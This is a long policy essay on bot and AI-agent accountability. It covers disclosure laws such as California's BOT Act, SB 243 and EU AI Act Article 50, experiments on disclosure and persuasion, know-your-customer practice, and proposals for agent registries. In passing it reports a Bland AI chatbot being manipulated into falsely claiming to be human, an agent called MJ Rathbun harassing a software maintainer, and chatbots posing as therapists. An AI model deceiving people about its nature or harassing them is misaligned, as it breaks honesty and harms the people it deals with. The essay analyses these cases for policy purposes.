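The grade partly determines whether the shelter's calls get through. If the shelter's phone company assigned the substitute number, an A is accurate. If another company assigned it, a cautious signer may give only a B, and call-blocking software may be more likely to block the call. Lingo's promise to give an A only for numbers it assigned itself makes sense after the New Hampshire robocalls, but applying that rule to every phone company would lower the grades of honest callers who get their numbers elsewhere.

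In October 2025 the FCC proposed that phone companies send the caller's verified name whenever they indicate to a recipient's phone that a call has an A-level attestation. The name would help people decide whether their bank is really calling, but it could also endanger a woman whose partner checks her phone and sees the name of a shelter.

Customer vetting also affects her. If the April 2026 proposal leads phone companies to demand identification for prepaid phones, she may have to give her name and address to a company whose records could leak or whose staff her partner might know. The FCC has said it does not want its rules to create new risks by forcing companies to collect sensitive data without safeguards.

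## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

In California, an automatic dialer may play a recorded message only after a live person has spoken to whoever answers. That person must give the name, address and telephone number of any business behind the call, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording, and disclose if it uses an artificial voice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, a 2025 analysis of a bill about bots, lists this rule among existing state laws.

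Under the rule, people learn both that a machine is calling and whose machine it is. Most laws on online bots require a bot to disclose only that it is a bot, not which bot it is or who runs it, so someone the bot has cheated still doesn't know whom to sue.

### California's BOT Act

Since 1 July 2019, California has restricted undisclosed bots under Senate Bill 1001, known as the BOT Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot only if all of the following are true:

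1. The bot communicates online with a person in California. A bot is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person.
2. The user of the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
3. The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
4. The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

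Anyone who discloses the bot escapes liability. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

The table applies these conditions to four cases, supposing that each involved people in California. The two mattress examples are invented.

| | Online bot | Hides that it is a bot | Deceives about content | Sale or vote | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
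| A bot posts fake customer reviews of a mattress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A shop's chatbot, "Katie", poses as a person but gives accurate prices | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| MJ Rathbun attacks a software maintainer | Yes | No | Arguably | No | No |
| A robocall imitates President Biden | No, it is a phone call | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Katie's owner probably isn't liable, because the Act requires that the owner both hide the bot and try to deceive customers about the content of its messages. The case against the owner would be much stronger if the chatbot claimed to sleep on the same mattress. The Act covers harassment only if the harasser is trying to sell something or influence a vote.

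The Act names no enforcer, sets no penalty of its own and gives victims no right to sue. The law firm Akin Gump suggested in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) that regulators and plaintiffs might try to use the state's unfair competition law instead. After more than seven years, there appears to be no public record of a lawsuit, settlement or official action under the BOT Act. Some honest businesses may still label their chatbots because of it, but it seems to give dishonest operators little reason to worry.

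AB 410, the bill that the committee analysed, would have addressed this. With the committee's amendments, it would have covered any autonomous bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human, whatever its purpose. The bot would have had to disclose itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked. The bill would have expressly allowed state and local prosecutors to seek civil penalties. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that a later committee shelved the bill on 29 August 2025.

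### Companion chatbots and other state laws

Other states have mostly left out California's intent requirement. Since May 2024, Utah has required businesses that use generative AI with consumers to say so when a consumer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires a notice if a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. According to the law firm Cooley's survey *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), at least six states passed chatbot laws in 2025, and state regulators, who generally enforce such laws, can seek a penalty for each violation. State legislators introduced nearly 100 more chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

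Several of the new laws concern companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. It also requires regular reminders for users the company knows are minors.

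SB 243 also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus their lawyers' fees, as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains. Users can therefore enforce SB 243 themselves, whereas the BOT Act has no enforcer. Lawsuits work here only because companion chatbots come from companies that want customers to find them. The victim of an anonymous spam bot could have the same right but wouldn't know whom to sue.

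States have acted against chatbot companies, but generally under older, broader laws. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it broke laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. The same day, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of the company behind Character.AI, some of whose chatbot characters presented themselves as therapists and doctors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions possible consumer protection and privacy violations, but no breach of a bot-disclosure law. No official action under a state disclosure law appears to have become public, nor any judgment or settlement under SB 243's right to sue.

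### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the BOT Act because it applies even when no one intends to deceive. Article 50(1) requires providers, the companies or people who offer AI systems under their own name, to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. It exempts some police uses and systems that are obviously AI to a reasonably attentive person.

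This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It left most of Article 50 unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). However, it gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a different Article 50 duty, to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

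The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain the most important text for agents. The Commission wants agents to disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". An agent that emails a hotel to book a room would have to reveal whom it was booking for. Providers that can't predict when their agents will deal with people should build them to disclose themselves whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold signed statements about an agent's identity and authority, which the hotel could then check.

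The duty to disclose doesn't apply when agents exchange messages that never reach a person. When a person is involved, the Commission doesn't accept a machine-readable mark alone if people can't see it, so a Web Bot Auth signature presumably wouldn't be enough.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Article 50(1) mentions only informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, so a company could reasonably argue that the Commission has added the duty to name the principal.

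Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Any affected person can complain to the authorities. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, has published guidance that covers agents. No authority appears to have announced a fine in Article 50's first four months.

Most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no documented default of disclosing themselves, so providers have a lot of work to do. Even a provider that complies can't guarantee that its agent will keep disclosing itself. The California committee describes a customer service bot from Bland AI that was instructed to disclose that it was AI but was easy to manipulate into claiming to be human.

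Article 50(1) is also poorly suited to self-hosted agents. OpenClaw's developers could build in a disclosure, but a user could delete it. Since the duty falls on providers, a user who deleted the disclosure for a private project might not break Article 50.

### What disclosure does to sales and persuasion

Some businesses have a strong financial reason to avoid disclosure. In a field experiment reported in 2019, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient salespeople, but telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation cut purchase rates by over 79%. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes the study as the first large-scale experiment on AI sales.

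Suppose a company makes 100,000 such calls, sells to 10% of customers and earns $20 per sale (the numbers are invented). If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, profits fall from $200,000 to $40,000, so hiding the bot is worth $160,000. A $1 million fine would deter the company only if it expected at least a 16% chance of paying, and the actual chance is evidently far lower.

Newer experiments on political persuasion have found that the label alone does very little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, but participants saw one of three things:

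- no disclosure
- a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI
- the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

Participants rated their support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Showing people the instructions as well roughly halved the shift, to 6.3 points, and made them more willing to punish the campaign behind the chatbot.

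The label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Almost everyone said so afterwards, including 98–99% of those who saw no label. Luo's customers had answered a phone call and presumably thought they were speaking to a person. The persuasion experiment also couldn't measure how many people would refuse to talk to a labelled bot, because participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas Luo's customers could hang up.

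This explanation probably isn't complete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI persuaded people about equally well whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. People may care more about who is talking to them when buying something than when weighing arguments.

More detailed disclosure doesn't always help shoppers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants in total, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Some participants saw a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products and a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products, but these weren't enough to make the persuasion apparent. Reading a chatbot's instructions may reveal much more than seeing an advertising label.

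The incentive to hide a bot therefore depends on what it is for. A scammer who poses as a victim's bank or grandson would probably fail after admitting to using a bot. Spammers might lose little if their readers already assume the messages are automated. Harassers may not mind disclosure at all. MJ Rathbun was openly an AI agent, and some readers still took its side.

### Finding whoever runs an undisclosed bot

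To punish someone for hiding a bot, a prosecutor must show that the account is automated and then find the person behind it. A disclosure law doesn't make that person easier to find, so prosecutors can enforce it only when investigators can identify the person some other way. If investigators can identify a fraudster, prosecutors can usually bring a fraud charge without a disclosure law.

The California committee accepted that bad actors "likely would not disclose" their bots, but hoped that labels on other bots would make consumers more aware and vigilant. The labels might do that, but people used to seeing them could also assume that any account without one is human, which would make an undisclosed bot more convincing.

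Even showing that an account is automated is difficult. The committee cites 2024 research in which bots built on models such as ChatGPT went undetected on major social media platforms. Most of the 1,000 participants in a related study couldn't tell bots' posts from people's.

Platforms have far more information than a prosecutor, and they can close a suspicious account without finding its owner. Meta acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024. The BOT Act, however, places no duty on platforms. There is a serious argument for leaving them out, because platforms that have to review suspected bots quickly will sometimes mistake people for bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment’s Threat Model* warns that badly designed labelling laws could suppress the speech of the people they are meant to protect, and cites mandates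 for rapid review as an example.

Even if every bot disclosed itself, some harms would remain. Lamo and Calo (2019) note in *Regulating Bot Speech* that many political bots do harm because there are so many of them, by inflating a politician's following or flooding a discussion with abuse. Labelled bots can do this too. Labels would make it easier for platforms to filter bots out, but Lamo and Calo worry that foreign governments could use the same labels to censor bots that criticise them.

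### Making people prove that they are human

Lamo and Calo's main concern is that enforcement could unmask anonymous human speakers. They imagine a Twitter account that posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One politician, who is running for re-election, notices that the account keeps making the same complaint in replies to his followers. He suspects a bot and asks a prosecutor to enforce a disclosure law. The prosecutor then has to pursue whoever is behind the account. If that is a person, they may have to give up their anonymity to show that they have broken no law.

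A bot disclosure law reduces privacy when someone checks whether an unlabelled account should have had a label, although the label itself reveals nobody's name. A politician can also cause this loss of privacy by wrongly accusing an account of being a bot.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects a right to speak anonymously. The leading case is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it. The Supreme Court struck the law down, describing anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

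The right to speak anonymously isn't absolute. As Lamo and Calo explain, the Supreme Court has since upheld disclosure rules for campaign advertisements and allowed a state to release the names of people who signed a referendum petition. Many courts will also unmask an anonymous speaker in a defamation case, but only after the speaker has had a chance to object and the plaintiff has produced evidence for every part of the claim. Lamo and Calo criticize the bot laws they examined for offering no comparable procedure to someone wrongly accused of being a bot.

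Supporters of disclosure can reply that a narrow law would expose few people to this risk. The BOT Act covers only sales and elections, and a violation must involve deception about the content of a message as well as about the bot. A prosecutor who respected these limits would want evidence of deception before demanding the critic's name. Lamo and Calo themselves recommend narrow laws aimed at specific harms, perhaps starting with commercial bots, because US courts protect advertising less than political speech.

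This reply is much stronger for sales than for elections. The critic in Lamo and Calo's example is writing about a candidate before a vote. The BOT Act covers such speech, and the right to anonymity is strongest for it. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests expanding the commercial part of the Act so that lawmakers can avoid expressly targeting political content.

The California committee defended the broader AB 410 on different grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected that requiring every bot to disclose itself would violate the First Amendment. The committee replied that generative AI output has only a loose connection to any human's speech, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules that don't depend on what a speaker says. This reply may answer the objections of an operator who wants to keep a bot's nature secret, but it doesn't help a human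 mistaken for a bot.

Lamo and Calo would let a platform or another third party confirm that an account belongs to a human without revealing which human. They also suggest penalties for people who falsely accuse someone of being a bot in order to silence them. No such system existed for this purpose in 2019, though proofs of personhood now attempt something similar. Prosecutors would also have to accept the confirmation, or they could keep investigating until they had a name. In 2019 an accused person could usually prove they were human by holding a conversation, but chatbots can now do that too.

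The European Commission's guidance raises the problem of anonymity more directly, because it calls for agents to name their principals even when nobody suspects wrongdoing. A prospective tenant might want an agent to ask a landlord about mould before revealing the tenant's name. An American state law requiring every agent that distributes political messages to name its principal would closely resemble Ohio's, and *McIntyre* suggests that it would be hard to defend in court.

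## Know-your-customer checks

The European Commission wants an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for. Banks have had to ask their customers much the same question for decades under rules against money laundering, the practice of making the proceeds of crime look legitimate. The part of those rules that requires banks to verify their customers is called "know your customer", or KYC. Few industries have spent as much time or money trying to link every account to a real person.

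### What a bank has to do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standards for these checks, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. National laws differ in detail, but an invented example shows the usual duties. A man asks a bank to open an account for Bluewater Trading, a company he says imports kettles.

1. The bank identifies him, normally from a passport or another government document, and checks that the company exists.
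2. It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the company, known as the "beneficial owner". Many countries set the threshold at 25% of the shares.
3. It monitors the account. Forty strangers each pay in €900, and the whole sum goes abroad within the hour, which is odd for a kettle importer.
4. It reports its suspicion to a government office, the financial intelligence unit, without telling the customer.
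5. It keeps the documents and payment records, typically for five years after the customer leaves.

The first two steps are mainly meant to prevent crime, since a criminal who has to show a passport may go elsewhere. The reports and records help investigators after a crime. A system can do one well and the other badly. For example, a bank that accepts every fraudster but keeps accurate copies of their passports prevents almost no crime, yet it gives the police plenty of evidence.

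FATF also expects a "risk-based approach", in which riskier customers get more scrutiny.

### Shopping for a company with no owner

A shell company has no staff and makes nothing, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most shell companies serve legal purposes. They become a problem when nobody has recorded the real owner, because police can then trace a payment to the company but not to the person behind it. In practice, whether the owner is recorded depends on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients.

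In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask for identification. Around 2011, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked for help setting up a confidential company, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider would need. They counted a provider as fully compliant if it required a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it accepted something weaker.

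Of the providers' replies, 48% fell short of full compliance and 22% asked for no identification at all. The results by type of country surprised nearly everyone in the field. (The last column follows from the middle one.)

| Where the provider was | Emails needed, on average, to get one offer with no ID | Share of emails that got such an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4.0% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8.3% |
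| Rich countries | 7.8 | 12.8% |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 | 9.2% |

The American figure makes American providers look better than they are, because 77% of them never replied. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Providers in tax havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands, which had been under foreign pressure to reform, never offered an untraceable company. Several countries that regulate these providers also had near-perfect records, so the rule can work when enforced.

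The researchers also varied how risky the customer looked, and assigned the versions to providers at random. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Norway or Australia. The corruption version came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism version was a citizen of, say, Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. These are the results for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent:

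| Supposed customer | Offer with no ID | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 45% |
| Corruption risk | 9% | 14% | 15% | 8% | 54% |
| Terrorism risk | 5% | 11% | 15% | 10% | 58% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 50% |

The apparently corrupt official could get an untraceable company as easily as the Norwegian could. Findley and colleagues found it particularly worrying that the corruption email drew fewer demands for certified ID, but most of that drop occurred because fewer providers replied. Among those who did reply, the share demanding certified ID fell only from 34% to 33%.

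They also argue that silence seldom meant caution, since 91% of the international providers that had never answered ignored a harmless follow-up too. This is probably right for most of them, but it can't explain why providers ignored the terrorism email more often than the low-risk one. Some were evidently screening customers by not replying.

Reminding providers of the FATF rule made no clear difference. In the United States, mentioning enforcement by the tax authority reduced offers that required no ID from 11% to 8%, which suggests that providers cared more about who might punish them than about what the rule said.

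The researchers never bought a company, so the experiment may have missed providers that would have asked for a passport later. But it measured how providers behaved when they didn't know they were being watched, which is rare in studies of money laundering.

### The same test ten years later

The team repeated the test in 2020–21, after a decade of stricter laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers that required no ID rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of emails, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the safest reading is that nothing improved.

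They also compared providers' behaviour in the first round with the laws in force in 2010. Places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The rules in the United States were much better on paper than in practice.

Banks, which are supervised more closely than company-formation firms, did little better at telling customers apart. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked every internationally connected bank in the world for an account. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. They responded just as little to how much money the customer offered, so greed is an unlikely explanation. Findley and colleagues think staff may follow the same script out of habit, whoever writes in. David Lewis, then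 FATF's executive secretary, had made a similar complaint in 2019, citing "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks and a "tick-box process".

### How much criminal money the authorities recover

*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), estimated that criminals had about $1.6 trillion available to launder in 2009. Authorities seized or froze much less than 1%, probably around 0.2%, of the money laundered through the financial system. UNODC warned readers to treat its estimates with caution because every method of measuring hidden money has large gaps.

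The researcher Ronald Pol used this kind of figure in 2020 to criticize anti-money-laundering controls. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1%, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. UNODC's percentage also works out at about $3 billion, so the two sources mostly disagree about the total amount of criminal funds, and both totals are rough. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol also objects that governments rate their systems by simplistic measures that can't capture outcomes.

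The seizure rate is a poor measure of prevention. If KYC checks worked perfectly, criminals would keep their money out of banks, and there would be nothing to seize. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) makes this argument using a study of six Dutch cash-smuggling operations from 2003 to 2011. Drug traffickers who wanted to send €300,000 from the Netherlands to Colombia paid about 3% to change the cash into €500 notes, another 2–3% to a courier with a doctored suitcase, and more to the organisers. The full cost came to 10–15%, or €30,000 to €45,000, whereas a bank transfer at 0.5% would have cost €1,500.

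This is another form of the blocking condition from the first section, in which the controls make crime more expensive even when nobody gets caught. It is a good argument, but six operations that the police happened to break up can't show how much criminal money avoids banks. Readers of the blog also pointed out that the extra money criminals spend goes to other criminals.

The broadest recent review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), supports the sceptics on prevention. It found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. FATF itself found that strong compliance with its recommendations didn't necessarily reduce illegal activity, according to *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying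 Offences* (Levi, 2020) suggests that nobody can settle the argument because the system's designers never made clear what it should achieve, so nobody gathered the data that would show whether it had succeeded.

### More reports, and what investigators do with them

*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) found no reliable evidence that more reports, which governments often count as a sign of success, lead to more convictions. It compared reports from 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions up to 2016. Reports per head rose by almost 240% in the average country, and convictions rose too. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though with diminishing returns. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant when the paper compared each country with itself over time and allowed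 for a trend common to all of them.

Jensen and colleagues describe a model by the economist Előd Takáts that offers an explanation. A bank that expects a fine for missing a suspicious payment, but no penalty for a useless report, will report almost everything. Investigators then have trouble finding the reports that matter. Bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call these filings "cover-my-ass reports".

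The Netherlands seems to have gone through this recently. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) found that, after large settlements and pressure from the supervisor, Dutch banks more than doubled their reports, from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to over 530,000 in 2024. The financial intelligence unit didn't assess the quality of the reports and didn't know which ones it had dealt with. However, Dutch law sets a lower threshold for reporting than other EU countries do, a difference that new EU rules will remove in 2027.

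The case for KYC is much stronger when it comes to helping investigators. Nazzari and Reuter, who are scathing about the rest of the system, accept that it helps enforce laws against criminal enterprises. The criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority, the IRS (2026), reports that almost 89% of its investigations in the 2025 financial year had a bank filing on the main subject, though only 11.7% began with one.

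The gap between those two numbers suggests that filings help mostly once an investigator already has a suspect. The 89% somewhat overstates their value, because banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and the existence of a filing doesn't show that it helped. The IRS also published the figures while defending the current threshold for cash reports. Still, Shambaugh had no bank record with a verified name to work from when he tried to find MJ Rathbun's operator.

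### The bill, and who ends up without an account

Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* estimates the worldwide cost of compliance at over $200 billion a year, while Pol estimates $300 billion. The Dutch banks that the Court of Audit examined had about 13,000 full-time staff working on compliance in 2024.

Even so, banks don't always do these checks. Handling dirty money is profitable. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), a summary of Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that regulators have fined virtually every large American and West European bank. The fines did not lower share prices. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminal networks had moved some $670 million through its accounts.

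The checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and a bank that demands a passport can't easily serve them. People with documents may still appear risky to a bank. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that migrant churches and mosques faced far more inconvenience from checks than Catholic and Protestant churches, and it saw signs of discrimination. It couldn't establish whether the groups under closer scrutiny posed a higher risk.

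A bank can also cut its risk by abandoning a whole market. Gordon (2025) describes retail banks that withdrew from Africa because they feared breaking American rules, which sanctions made even harder to follow. South Sudan couldn't meet FATF's recommendations and has had trouble getting international finance. An agent registry that required a verified passport from every principal would exclude many of the same people. Services might well refuse agents from whole countries for the same reason banks withdrew.

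Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retired woman in Maryland who was a victim of identity theft and had probably become a straw principal for a launderer without knowing it. Somebody deposited a $10,000 cheque in her account, with her name typed on the back instead of signed. The bank closed the account and, as she remembers it, told her, "Lady, you're a criminal." No other bank in the state would take her, her Social Security payments stopped reaching her, and she borrowed from her daughters. It took 16 months and a volunteer lawyer to clear her name.

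### Borrowed names

Some straw principals agree to let someone else act under their name. A money mule, for example, receives stolen money in an account that passed every check, sends it on and keeps a cut. Some mules rent out the whole account, including the login. The KYC record then accurately identifies the mule but not the person behind the transactions.

This limits how much identity checks can deter fraud. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster who rents a verified account for $500 and uses it to steal $5,000 before the bank closes it has spent a tenth of the takings to get past the check, while the mule who rented out the account faces the police. Penalties may deter some people from renting out their names, which would raise the price, but a student short of money may not understand the risk until the account is frozen.

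The same method works outside banking. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at 309 US companies. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, so the employers thought they knew whom they had hired. Chapman kept the employers' laptops in her house to make the work appear to come from the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

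A fraudster can also invent a person. The news site 404 Media reported in February 2024 that a service called OnlyFake was selling pictures of forged identity documents for $15, and that its reporter had used one to pass the checks at a cryptocurrency exchange. That November the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned banks that criminals were using AI to alter or generate photographs for identity documents. Counts of such forgeries are unreliable, because people who use them successfully look like ordinary customers. A service that receives only a picture of a document has trouble detecting forgeries. Reading the signed chip in a modern passport is much harder to fool, but it can't detect that the owner of a genuine passport is renting it out.

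### Who may look up an owner

Company registers could make shell companies less useful by recording their beneficial owners. In 2018 the European Union told its members to let anyone look up these owners. Supporters argued that journalists and campaigners would notice what officials missed. In Britain's public register, Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. The public could see that these entries were absurd, but nobody had checked them before they were registered. Britain began to require identity verification for company directors and owners in November 2025.

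The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to company ownership registers on 22 November 2022, in a case against Luxembourg's register. The court found that letting anyone with an internet connection see owners' names, nationalities and shareholdings seriously interfered with private life, and that fighting money laundering did not make so much exposure strictly necessary. It accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups have a legitimate interest in the data, and a 2024 directive gives them access on that basis.

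The American dispute was about whether to collect the information at all. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Investigators could have access to the register, as could banks under certain conditions, but the public could not. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The Treasury presented this as relief for small businesses. The exemption left the United States, which had done so badly in Global Shell Games, without a federal record of who owns most of its companies, although banks still have to ask companies that open accounts who their owners are.

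An agent register would face both disputes. A public register would let stalkers look up an agent's principal. If access were limited to the authorities, victims of a hostile agent would have to persuade an official to look on their behalf, and false entries would survive longer.

### Customer checks by AI and cloud companies

Companies that sell access to AI models also hold customer accounts, usually with an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number. Some now ask for more information. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through its developer interface, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by entities in countries where it doesn't offer service, such as China, so it now has to find out who owns its customers,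 as banks do.

Companies mostly run these checks by choice. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but no final rule appears to have followed. The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require model providers to identify their users.

Account records have helped providers stop misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets. Anthropic closed the group's accounts and warned the organisations affected. In both cases it detected the misuse from the accounts' activity. A customer's name is more useful afterwards, when police want to find the person or the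 provider wants to stop them from signing up again.

Signing up again is easy at scale, even when the company is looking for Sybil attacks. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models, partly through commercial services that resell access.

Resale defeats identification even when every account is genuine. A reseller opens accounts, or buys stolen logins, and passes on requests from hundreds of customers whom the provider never checks. If the provider bans one account, the customers move to another. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with illicitly resold access or cheap open models.

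Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account. A spammer who does this on a private computer leaves the developer with no customer record or log of prompts. But the spammer's agent may still need a rented server, a domain, a phone number or somewhere to receive money, and the supplier of each could check its customer. This is a reason to put identity checks where agents do consequential things instead of relying on the model's developer.

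### Know your agent

The phrase "know your agent" covers several ideas, from Loosemore's rule that agents must sign their requests to Curato's demand for a verified human behind each one. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a legal person who is responsible for it. The agent then shows services an identifier that, like a licence plate, means nothing to most people but can be traced through the registry.

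The registry can also hold a profile that records the agent's underlying model, its principal, what the principal has authorised and who approved it. A service decides how much of this it needs. It might ignore identity when an agent reads a web page, check only that a registration exists when the agent posts a comment, and ask for the principal's name before a large transfer. A neutral party could keep the sensitive details in escrow and release them through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials.

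That makes more sense than asking everyone for everything, and it resembles the risk-based approach that FATF has urged on banks. Banks' experience suggests it will be hard to carry out. Their busy staff applied one script to every customer, and automated services may do the same. Like the phone companies, a registry that charges for registrations would also have a financial reason not to ask awkward questions.

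The term "legal person" creates another difficulty because it includes companies. An operator could register an agent to a shell company, Bluewater Trading, and a victim who persuaded a court to open the escrow would find only that company. The problem would get worse if the law let agents run companies by themselves. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering allowing such companies and that a similar proposal has appeared in Delaware. They warn that people could use agents with legal personhood to escape liability.

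Company credentials deal with part of this. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies, called Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs). The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed digital credential built on this code. An approved issuer checks the company and signs the credential, and the company can then sign further credentials for people who act for it. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF now wants to extend these credentials to agents. A supplier's agent could then prove which company sent it, what it is allowed to do and when that permission expires.

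This would be useful between businesses that already want to deal with each other. For example, it would make a well-known company's purchasing agent harder to impersonate. But an LEI record covers a company's parent companies, not the people who own them, so a valid credential doesn't rule out a straw owner. The credential also wouldn't help a private person who wants an agent to book a table.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of either scheme that measured fraud, or even how often a registry accepts a false principal. Global Shell Games suggests an inexpensive way to measure false acceptances. Researchers could apply to agent registries as fictitious principals, some harmless and some plainly suspicious, and count how many received an identifier without proof of identity.

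## Real-name rules and registered phone lines

Banks check the identity of people who move money. From 2007 to 2012, South Korea required similar checks for people who commented on popular websites, and most governments now require them for people who buy prepaid SIM cards. Supporters of both rules expected people to behave better, or at least be easier to catch, if their names were on record.

### South Korea's verified commenters

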